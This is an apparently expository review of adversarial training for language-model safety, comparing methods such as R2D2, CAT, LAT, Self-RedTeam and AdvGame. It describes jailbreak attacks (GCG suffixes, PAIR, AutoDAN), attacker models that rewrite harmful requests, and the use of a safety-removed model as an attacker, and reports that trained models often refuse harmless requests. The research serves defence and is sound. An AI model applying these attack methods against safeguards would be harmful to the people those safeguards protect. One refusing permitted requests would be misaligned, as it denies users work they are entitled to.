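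## Language models trained against gradient-based perturbations

A prompt changes only by whole tokens, and the gradient at one token poorly predicts the loss at another. An adversary that searches over text therefore has to run the model on many candidate prompts and keep the best one. R2D2 compares 512 candidate suffixes at each search step. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million forward and backward passes for its 2,000 updates, compared with 234,000 for a full CAT run. An adversary that perturbs the embeddings or later hidden layers can take small steps instead.

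### Training against stored suffixes

Mazeika and others introduced R2D2 in 2024. Each iteration uses 224 ordinary conversations and 32 harmful requests. R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes from earlier iterations, so the search doesn't have to start from scratch. It runs for five steps against the current weights, and the improved suffixes refresh the pool. The weights then take one step to lower three losses. Write x for the request, δ for the alteration, y for a refusal and ŷ for a harmful answer:

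- The "toward" loss, −log p(y | x + δ), falls as the refusal becomes more probable.
- The "away" loss, −log(1 − p(ŷ | x + δ)), falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable.
- The utility loss is the usual training loss on the ordinary conversations.

δ has no norm bound and is limited only by the number of tokens in the suffix. The pool lets a suffix improve over many iterations, but its older suffixes were optimized against earlier weights, so this adversary lags behind the model, unlike CAT's.

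### Training against shifted embeddings

CAT uses the same three kinds of loss but a different adversary. In each of its ten steps, the adversary moves every coordinate of every embedding up or down by a fixed amount, whichever makes ŷ more probable. No token's total shift may be longer than ε. For Mistral-7B, ε is 0.05 times the average length of an embedding. For Gemma and Phi-3, the paper's text gives 0.1 but its list of settings gives 0.3. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a permitted shift is unlikely to turn one token's embedding into another's. The adversary also can't add a suffix, because shifting embeddings doesn't change the number of tokens.

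The model then minimises

−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

where x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its reply, and y is always the sentence "Sorry, I can't do that." The middle term has no minimum, since log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. This is one of the two terms that Xhonneux and colleagues cap. They almost switch it off below a cut-off, −5 for most models, and do the same to the refusal term below 0.5. Once both terms pass their cut-offs, the adversarial loss is nearly flat by design. A level curve would then mean only that the model had reached the thresholds on the shifts the adversary found.

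Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), replaces these terms with a target. It computes

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

where p₀ is the original model's probability, and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2. The odds of a refusal against the harmful answer should then be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as the original model's odds without one. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything, so CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It makes 360 updates, each on 64 harmful requests, in 20 passes.

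### Training against shifted activations

Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. developed latent adversarial training (LAT) in 2024. The model processes the prompt up to a chosen layer, the adversary shifts the activations there, and the remaining layers compute the output from the shifted activations. In the version by Casper et al., the adversary raises the loss on the correct answer. In the version by Sheshadri et al., it tries to make the model produce a particular harmful answer, as in CAT.

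He and colleagues describe the training procedure for a text classifier. The adversary starts with a random shift, of length at most ε, to the activations of the last 20 tokens. It takes eight gradient steps of length ε/5 and projects the shift back whenever its length exceeds ε. Training then updates the weights once to reduce the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the shifted activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, they attacked layer 4 with ε = 1.0. The search takes slightly less computation than CAT's because it backpropagates only to the attacked layer.

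### Attack success and lost usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with GCG, with the request-rewriting attack PAIR, and with AutoDAN, which produces readable jailbreak prompts. The attack columns show success rates on 40 harmful requests. The last column is a score out of ten for the quality of the model's conversational replies.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality |
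|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
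| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these rows. Its results table labels the second Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and settings describe CAT. The text also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40%.

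Training against shifted embeddings greatly reduced the success of GCG, although no GCG suffix lies inside the training ball. It reduced PAIR's success much less on two of the models. On Mistral, CAT cut the number of requests on which GCG succeeded from 35 to 7, but cut PAIR's only from 36 to 31. R2D2, which trains on suffixes, also reduced GCG's success much more than PAIR's.

Every model in the table trained with CAT or CAPO lost 0.6 to 1.8 points of chat quality. Llama-2, which the table leaves out, lost only about 0.2 points with CAT. Testing on the 40 harmless requests can also miss refusals. On 5,700 exam questions in chat format, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model and their own models often refused or answered based on a request's grammar rather than its content, which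 they attribute to training data in which harmful requests share one style.

Training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack reduced GCG's success by only 2.5 percentage points, so the gains come from the perturbations. Training with a one-step adversary reduced GCG's success by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the default ten steps. That gap is four requests out of 40, too few to show that one step is better, but ten steps gave no visible advantage against GCG.

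### An unsolved inner problem and a wrong perturbation set

A model that still fails after training can fail for different reasons. Let Φ_train be the worst-case loss over the alterations that training allowed, and Φ_test the worst-case loss over those that the test attack may use. If δ is the alteration that the training adversary found, then

Φ_test(θ) = f(θ, δ) + [Φ_train(θ) − f(θ, δ)] + [Φ_test(θ) − Φ_train(θ)]

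The term f(θ, δ) is the loss recorded in the training log. The difference Φ_train − f is the exploitability within the permitted set. If it is large, the inner problem is unsolved, and more ascent steps or more starting points could help. The difference Φ_test − Φ_train measures how much higher the loss can be under test attacks than under any perturbation allowed in training. If it is large, the perturbation set is wrong, and solving the inner problem exactly during training wouldn't have prevented the failure.

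A training log can't show whether the adversary failed to solve the inner problem or the perturbation set was too narrow. In the role-play game, the rules allowed translation attacks that the adversary never found, so the inner problem was unsolved. If the rules had allowed only role-play, the log would have been the same, but the fault would have been in the perturbation set.

Mistral's remaining weakness to PAIR is more likely due to training against the wrong set of perturbations. PAIR rewrites the request, changing its length and most of its tokens, which takes it far outside a ball of radius 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their finished models with embedding shifts inside the training radius, and these models resisted better than the originals. With no radius limit, the same kind of attack drove the loss to zero on every model. The gradients could therefore still guide an attack,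 so useless gradients don't explain the resistance inside the ball. But a better attack inside the ball might still succeed.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks can stand in for text attacks. Those figures imply a sample of only four models. All four are versions of Gemma and the only text attack compared is GCG, so the correlation can't show whether the relationship holds for other model families or for PAIR.

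### R2D2, CAT and LAT on the same classifiers

He and colleagues reran R2D2, CAT and LAT on tasks that are easier to score than chat. Three models labelled film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), and one of them, Pythia-1.4B, also sorted email into spam and non-spam (EnronSpam) and checked passwords (PasswordMatch). An attack succeeds if it flips a correct label.

In each round of their R2D2, a GCG search attacks 200 examples and adds the results to the pool. The method then draws 1,000 examples, 80% of them adversarial, favouring recent attacks and those with a high loss, and makes 200 weight updates. The schedule lengthens the search from 11 steps in the first round to 32 in the eighth, but He and colleagues set the number of rounds by the available computation and stopped every run after four to seven.

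The weight updates account for less than 3% of R2D2's computation, and the search for suffixes takes the rest. Per training example, R2D2 used about 22 times as much computation as LAT on Llama-3.1-8B and five to six times as much on the smaller models. The table gives GCG's success rate on 100 examples. "Low-rank" is He and colleagues' method, a form of latent training that adjusts only a small correction to the activations at one layer.

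| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| IMDB, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| IMDB, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| EnronSpam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 11% | – | 29% | 8% |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 4% | – | 88% | 52% |

On PasswordMatch, LAT barely helped, while R2D2 almost eliminated the attack. The inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a 10-token suffix changes much of the text, and He and colleagues conclude that latent training transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. Even random suffixes, with up to 500 tries per example, succeeded 51% of the time against LAT and never against R2D2. Because random tokens succeed so often, the failure looks like the result of training on the wrong perturbation set, not of gradient steps missing a rare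 peak.

That can't explain R2D2's 58% on Llama, because the test attack belonged to the set that R2D2 trained on. Both used 10-token suffixes from the same kind of search, and the test search ran for only 10 steps, fewer than in any training round. According to the paper, the examples attacked in training also came from the same group of 100 as the test examples, which should have favoured R2D2. Training had probably not converged. The learning rate on Llama was a quarter of the rate on the other models, because a higher one damaged accuracy on unaltered text. The learning rates sum to 0.005 over Llama's 1,000 updates, compared with 0.016 over Pythia's 800 and 0.028 over Qwen's 1,400. He et al. say that R2D2 might improve with more rounds. They also chose LAT's layer and radius by a sweep and report the best setting, which favours LAT.

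One ablation of the low-rank method changes only how well the adversary solves its problem. It varies the share of neurons removed from the copy of the network used to compute the shifts, while keeping the layer, radius and number of steps the same. On IMDB with Pythia, GCG's success rate against the finished model was 26% with the complete copy, 33% with a quarter of the neurons removed and 89% with half removed. Removing the quarter at random instead of by importance raised it to 95%. Training with a poor adversary can thus leave a model almost as vulnerable as no defence, even though the set of permitted shifts is the same. On EnronSpam, however, removing a quarter of the neurons lowered the success rate from 26% to 8%.

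Another ablation varied the size of the low-rank correction on Llama. With 4, 16, 32 and 64 directions in activation space, GCG succeeded 94%, 87%, 56% and 15% of the time respectively, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 97–98%. A small correction can therefore leave the worst-case loss high whatever the adversary does. A developer would be able to see this in f(θ, δ) in the equation above.

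### Reweighting the hardest requests

CAT averages its loss equally over the harmful requests in a batch, so one request on which the model fails badly counts no more than the others. In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave the adversary a second choice, which is how to weight the requests. Their method, WARDEN, allows any weights within a fixed divergence r of equal weights. The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If request i has loss L_i, the model then minimises

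λr + (λ + κ) log(mean of exp(L_i/(λ + κ)))

where κ is a small constant for numerical stability and λ is at least zero. As with the penalised weights on groups of data, each request's weight is proportional to exp(L_i/(λ + κ)). If four requests have losses 0, 0, 0 and 3, the hardest gets 87% of the weight when λ + κ = 1 and 31% when it is 10. The radius limits how far this can go. With CAT's eight harmful requests per batch and r = 0.1, the hardest can get at most about 29%, compared with 12.5% under equal weights.

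One version of WARDEN computes the best λ at every update, which solves the adversary's choice of weights exactly. The search for embedding shifts is the same as in CAT or CAPO. WARDEN can therefore put more training emphasis on failures the adversary already finds, but it adds no ascent steps or new kinds of perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues tested four chat models on 40 harmful requests. The average covers unaltered requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

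| Model and training | Unaltered requests | GCG | Average of four | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 25% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN | 17.5% | 5% | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 67.5% | 55% | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO with WARDEN | 32.5% | 27.5% | 20.6% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 2.5% | 32.5% | 10% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT with WARDEN | 2.5% | 17.5% | 5.8% | 95% |
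| Llama-3-8B, CAT, released model | 0% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, retrained | 2.5% | 22.5% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN | 0% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 100% |

Mistral trained with CAPO still answered 67.5% of unaltered requests, compared with 80% for the original model, so CAPO had hardly changed its behaviour on them. The perturbation set doesn't explain this, because an unaltered request is a shift of length zero, which lies inside every training ball. Either training hadn't lowered the loss enough on the training requests, or the refusals it taught didn't carry over to new ones. WARDEN halved the rate, which fits the idea that CAPO had trained too little on its hardest examples. Xhonneux and colleagues had tuned CAPO only for Gemma and Phi-3, so poorly chosen settings could also explain the 67.5%.

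On Zephyr, WARDEN's gain came with far more refusals of harmless requests. The two ordinary CAT versions of Llama-3 differ in a similar way. GCG succeeded on 1 of 40 requests against the released model, which answered 85% of harmless requests. It succeeded on 9 against the model that Zhang and colleagues retrained with the public code, which answered all harmless requests. They don't explain the difference, which may come from settings as well as chance. The difference in GCG success is larger than WARDEN's gain on Llama-3 and than most of its gains against GCG elsewhere.

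Zhang and colleagues also plot the training loss on Mistral. It falls over the run for both ways of choosing λ, with occasional spikes. Each point is the loss on a single batch under changing weights, so the plot can't show whether Φ was still falling when training stopped. Average attack success was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5 and 44.1% with ordinary CAPO. A large λ should behave almost like equal weighting if the losses are small, so part of that difference may be variation between runs.

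### Many directions at one layer

Targeted latent training usually steers the model towards one prepared harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) that the model then learns to resist only one way of failing, whereas real attacks draw out direct answers, role-play, code and replies in other languages. An alternative is to shift the model's activations along the average difference between its activations on harmless and harmful prompts. They say this has the same weakness, because it mostly produces direct answers.

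The adversary learns a set of directions, 512 in one experiment, and adds one of them, with a fixed length, at every token of an early layer. It has no target answer and instead looks for directions that produce large and varied changes in a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. It puts the average changes side by side in a matrix and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular, so the norm increases with variety as well as size. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to stay close to the original model's answers on ordinary ones.

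The table gives a StrongREJECT score averaged over seven attacks. The score rates how far an answer complies with a harmful request, so lower is better. It is not an attack success rate. "Refusals" is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refuses.

| Model | Score, original | Score, targeted LAT | Score, target-free | Refusals, original | Refusals, targeted LAT | Refusals, target-free |
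|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The biggest difference was on an attack that uses computer code, whose score on Qwen fell from 23.3 to 19.9 with targeted LAT and to 6.3 with the target-free method. The highest remaining score on Qwen, 11.6, was for TAP, which, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite requests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding shifts to activations explores only the region near the model's own representations.

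Of the four papers, theirs has the most direct evidence about convergence. During the adversary's search, the shifted model's StrongREJECT score and attack success rate both rise and then level off after a few steps, so running the search for longer would add little. But the adversary maximises the size and variety of changes in a layer, not the loss that the model minimises, so levelling off doesn't mean the adversary has found the worst direction.

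One experiment compared four ways of training Qwen, tracking the refusal loss under all 512 directions alongside the training loss. Training without an adversary converged fastest and reached the lowest training loss, but left the model much more vulnerable than the other methods did. Targeted LAT, which used one direction per step, reduced the vulnerability but didn't eliminate it. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512. The refusal loss under all the directions roughly tracks exploitability during training, although it favours the method that trained on those directions. The StrongREJECT scores, which come from other attacks, gave the same ranking.

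Whether targeted LAT failed because its inner problem was unsolved depends on which perturbations are permitted. If they include every shift of the given length at that layer, the targeted adversary could also have used the 512 directions, but it missed them because it was optimized towards a single answer. Optimizing a different objective found them, whereas more steps towards the same answer wouldn't have.

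### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The papers differ in what they record about convergence:

| Work | Training curves | Changes to the inner problem | Repeated runs | Were the test attacks in the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | None | One step against ten | None, because of the computation needed | No |
| He and colleagues | None | Weaker copy of the network | None reported | Yes for R2D2, no for CAT and LAT |
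| Zhang and colleagues | Loss and λ, both on Mistral | Weights on requests, same search | CAT retrained, with different results | Only unaltered requests |
| Chen and colleagues | Training loss and vulnerability on Qwen | Adversary's objective and number of directions | Single figures in the main results | No |

To test directly whether training left the inner problem unsolved, one can freeze the finished model and rerun the training adversary at the same radius with many more steps and starting points. If the loss rises sharply, the adversary was missing attacks within its radius. If the loss barely moves while text attacks still succeed, the perturbation set is more likely at fault. Xhonneux and colleagues come close to this test by running attacks within the training radius, but they compare trained models with untrained ones, not a short search with a long one.

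Retraining can test the same question if a developer changes one thing at a time. Taking more steps at the same radius can improve only the solution of the inner problem, while a larger radius or a new type of perturbation changes the set of allowed perturbations. MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and others, adds a new type by combining CAT's shifts with changes to the text itself. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the released Zephyr models, GCG succeeded on none of the requests against MixAT and 15% against CAT. On Llama-3, however, it succeeded on 12.5% against MixAT and 2.5% against CAT. Since retraining CAT alone moved the Llama-3 figure by 20 percentage points, these comparisons need several random seeds for each method and more than 40 requests.

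Doubling the number of weight updates per round in R2D2 would test whether the model trains enough on the suffixes already in the pool. Weight updates take less than 3% of the computation, so this would add less than 3% to the total. If GCG's success rate on Llama then fell well below 58%, the model had been trained too little on those suffixes. If it didn't, the next thing to try would be more rounds of search, which takes almost all of the computation.

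## Attacker and defender language models trained together

A language model attacker can rewrite a whole request, which widens the set of attacks that training covers. But the attacker also learns during training, so both models change at once, as in the games where gradient steps cycled instead of converging.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam (Liu et al., June 2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender, and only the instructions in its prompt determine its role. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten request. The model reasons in each role, but neither role sees the other's reasoning. A classifier then judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

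The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for the reverse. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total. If each of the two parts is worth 1 point, the defender scores as follows:

| Defender's answer | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
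| Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The safety theorem described in the first section applies to a simpler game, in which a refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. Liu and colleagues call that game's equilibrium the theoretical end point of their training.

Even at that equilibrium, the theorem guarantees only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose that on a prompt the attacker never uses, the defender gives a helpful answer worth 0.5 nine times out of ten and a harmful answer worth −1 the tenth time. Its average score is 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the equilibrium holds even though one answer in ten is harmful.

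The training also adds terms that the theorem leaves out. Both roles are rewarded for correct formatting, the attacker is also rewarded for keeping the seed's intent, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. With these terms, the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

Training used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmless. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are large improvements, but at the theorem's end point both rates, as measured by the judge, would be zero. Training was also short, taking about three and a half hours for the full method on the Llama model.

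Liu and colleagues also trained each role alone. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon scored almost perfectly in training but did worse on new attacks. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time against this defender and 27.2% against one trained by self-play. Both defenders lost much of their conversational quality, with win rates against GPT-4o of 22.5% and 21.0% respectively, compared with 36.9% for the original model. Mixing ordinary conversations into self-play raised the win rate to 38.1% but also raised the attack success rate to 37.2%.

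An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's intent. It used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. In self-play, the defender did poorly at first and then improved as the attacker's success rate fell. The falling rate could mean that the defender became stronger or that the attacker became weaker.

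### An equilibrium in which the defender always refuses

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, raise two objections to Self-RedTeam. One is that the theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness. In the theorem's game, the attacker does best by sending only malicious requests, on which no answer scores above zero. Against this attacker, a defender that refuses everything averages zero, and so does an ideal defender that refuses malicious requests and answers all others helpfully. Each forms an equilibrium with the attacker, and their scores are the same because they differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker never sends.

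The objection is correct for the theorem's game but much weaker for the game that Liu and colleagues trained on. With the scores in the table above, a defender that always refuses gets 0 on harmless requests, where a helpful answer would get 2. The attacker would therefore send harmless requests, and the defender would gain by answering them, so the pair is not at equilibrium. Harmless requests also come up regularly in training, because half of the seeds are harmless and the attacker earns points for keeping them harmless.

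A short training run can still produce a defender that refuses too much. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model without private reasoning, it complied with only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are worded to look suspicious. The original model complied with 98.4%, and the model trained with private reasoning complied with 93.6%.

### What shared weights do to the two roles

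The other objection is that sharing weights weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues point out that when an attack fails, the update makes the safe answer more probable and the failed attack less probable. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more probable and the harmful answer less probable. These changes can interfere with each other because they all act on the same weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model settles into "self-consistency", where it avoids writing prompts that it already handles well but does not discover fundamentally stronger attacks.

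The argument can be written with two gradients. Let V be the defender's average score. Let g_D be the direction in weight space that raises V by changing the answers, and g_A the direction that lowers V by changing the attacks. With shared weights, a step of size η moves the model by η(g_D + g_A). To first order, the two roles improve by these amounts:

- The defender gains η(‖g_D‖² + g_A·g_D) against the current attacker.
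- The attacker gains η(‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_D) against the current defender.

With separate weights, the product g_A·g_D disappears from both lines. Sharing weights slows both roles by the same amount when the product is negative and speeds both up when it is positive. For example, if g_D = (1, 0) and g_A = (−0.8, 0.6), the product is −0.8, and each role gains 0.2η instead of η. The algebra doesn't determine the sign, so the claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker needs experimental support.

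The reward curve would not show the interference. The first-order change in V is the defender's gain minus the attacker's gain, and the inner product of their gradients cancels in the subtraction, leaving η(‖g_D‖² − ‖g_A‖²). In the example, V doesn't change at all, whether or not the roles share weights. The curve can therefore be flat whether both players are improving quickly or hardly improving.

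La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and trains a separate low-rank adapter for each role. For Qwen2.5-14B, their largest adapters add 250 million weights, about 2% of the model. A full run took five hours on three H200 processors, which is only about 100 steps at the reported 168 to 192 seconds per step. Some runs collapsed, and the model produced only exclamation marks.

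Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and a separate model, GPT-5.4, judged the answers. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded for models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

| Attacker | Target | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Defender with its own adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

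The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because both attackers face the same target, and they support the claim that the shared-weight attacker is weaker. In the last two rows, both the attacker and the defender differ, so the gap could come from either. With 100 requests, each gap between the methods is roughly 2.5 to 3 standard errors.

Shared weights may not be the only cause. The attackers with separate adapters wrote prompts about three to four times as long, and La Malfa and colleagues think that length and varied wording were the key to their success. Training an adapter also differs from training all the weights. Stronger attackers did not reliably produce stronger defenders. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded against the separate-adapter defenders 72.1%, 75.6% and 70.6% of the time at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, compared with 88.5%, 72.6% and 66.1% for Self-RedTeam. Separate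 adapters therefore helped only the smallest model on this benchmark.

The attacker succeeded against the original 7B model 9% of the time. If an attacker rarely breaks a model that has had no adversarial training, a low success rate against the trained defender in a training log is weak evidence that the defender is robust.

### Two models with goals that are not exact opposites

Paulus and colleagues released AdvGame in December 2025. They train the attacker and defender as separate models because they argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum form because of the gibberish problem described in the first section.

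If the seed is harmful, the attacker gains when the defender complies. If the seed is harmless, the attacker gains when the defender deflects. Deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. Gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection, so producing it no longer brings a gain.

The judge compares the defender's answer with the seed and never sees the rewritten prompt, which makes the judge harder for the attacker to manipulate. But the attacker could then replace a harmless question with a different harmless one, and the defender's good answer would look like a deflection. A separate check therefore rejects rewrites that change the subject.

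Paulus and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium over tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every answer to every prompt. The defender's best answers to a prompt don't depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt, so we can solve the defender's problem first. As in the problem with a fixed multiplier λ, a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model gives an explicit solution, which weights each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β). The attacker then faces a fixed defender, and its own penalty likewise gives it a unique best policy. In this idealised game the defender's best policy stays the same as the attacker changes, so the players have no reason to cycle.

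A unique equilibrium can still be unsafe. Paulus and colleagues assume that the gap in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one to the other. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and β is 0.1, as in their experiments. If the judge prefers the safe answer in 90% of comparisons, the equilibrium defender almost never gives the harmful one. If the judge prefers the safe answer in only 60%, the defender still gives the harmful one about 14% of the time.

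The proof also assumes that the defender knows the seed. The best answer depends on the seed, but the defender never sees it in training, as Paulus and colleagues note. Its best reply then depends on how the attacker behaves, so the two can start circling again. Suppose the attacker can turn both a harmful seed and a harmless seed into the same ambiguous prompt. If the defender deflects the prompt, the attacker gains by using it for harmless seeds. The defender then does better by complying, after which the attacker gains by using the prompt for harmful seeds, and the cycle repeats. The drift penalties may damp this cycle, but the uniqueness proof doesn't cover it.

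### Moving averages as opponents

Paulus and colleagues use the moving averages of both models' weights not only to write the attacks and answers for training but also as the final models. They describe the decay rate as 0.95, which would make each average reflect mostly the last 20 or so steps. (Their formula, read literally, would put 95% of the weight on the newest model instead.)

The idea comes from Nash-MD, an earlier algorithm in which each new policy is a best reply to a blend of its predecessor and the reference model. For tabular policies, the algorithm's last iterate provably converges to the equilibrium. Sampling from that blend takes too much compute for a large language model, so developers use a moving average of the weights instead, which has no such guarantee.

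Using averaged models to write the training data helped in practice. When the current models wrote it instead, the reward curves were lower and the defender was less safe. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. That would be consistent with the attacker and defender each reacting to the other's latest change, but ordinary noise would also explain it.

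Another ablation compared a learning attacker with one that learned only to produce the right output format and was otherwise fixed. Training against the fixed attacker left the defender just as useful but less safe. The paper also tests GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works from a numerical score instead of pairwise preferences. With GRPO, the reward curves fluctuated far more, and the defender's validation reward eventually declined. The paper doesn't claim that GRPO always does worse, since better settings or a better reward might fix the problem.

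The table compares the main version of AdvGame with the original models and Self-RedTeam. All but the compliance rows are attack success rates.

| Model | Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
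| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Compliance with harmless requests | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame did best on attacks that resemble those in its training. Its seed prompts came from WildJailbreak, and its attacker, like PAIR, writes readable prompts. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG's unreadable strings, which were not part of AdvGame's training.

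On Llama, much of the safety came from refusing more. The AdvGame defender refused about 30% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, the set used in the compliance rows. The GRPO version complied with only 45.6% of them, and its attack success on WildJailbreak was 1.5%. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the main version's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The reward penalises deflecting harmless requests as well as complying with harmful ones, so a defender that still refuses 30% of one kind of harmless request has probably not found its best reply.

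Three papers report attack success rates on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training, and their results differ widely. The rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% in Liu and colleagues' tests, from 69.6% to 41.1% in Paulus and colleagues', and from 89.7% to 72.6% in La Malfa and colleagues'. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge and asked it about harm instead of refusal, which may explain part of the difference. An attack success rate from one paper is therefore not a reliable measure of how close another paper's run came to convergence.

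### Taking turns

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (February 2026) also split the attacker and defender into two models, but trained them in turn. In each round, the attacker stays frozen while the defender trains for a set number of steps, and then they swap. Apart from a formatting reward for the attacker, their rewards are exact opposites.

The theorem uses a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give its best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. This rules out the defender that gives one harmful answer in ten on an unused prompt, and also a defender that refuses everything when some other answer would score higher. If every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, a defender that always picks the best reply is always safe.

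That proof does not use the attacker. It assumes that the defender answers every prompt optimally, which is what training is meant to achieve, and safety follows directly. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and that their alternating procedure only approximates it. The defender trains only on prompts from the current attacker, so its answers to other prompts depend on how well the training generalises, but the theorem assumes that those answers are optimal too.

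Alternating training can also cycle. In the ambiguous-prompt example, a defender that trains long enough in its turn will switch completely to complying or to deflecting. The attacker then switches too, and the next round reverses both. Shorter turns make these swings smaller and the procedure more like simultaneous training, so the number of steps per turn matters in the same way as step size in gradient descent-ascent.

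Alternating training also needs a capable attacker from the start. Wen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so a run that began with it would use its first updates just to learn to attack. They first trained the attacker on thousands of worked examples that included the reasoning behind each harmful rewrite. Paulus and colleagues solved the same problem by using a version of Llama with its safety training removed. In a run of a few hundred steps, the attacker's initial ability may matter as much as what it learns during training.

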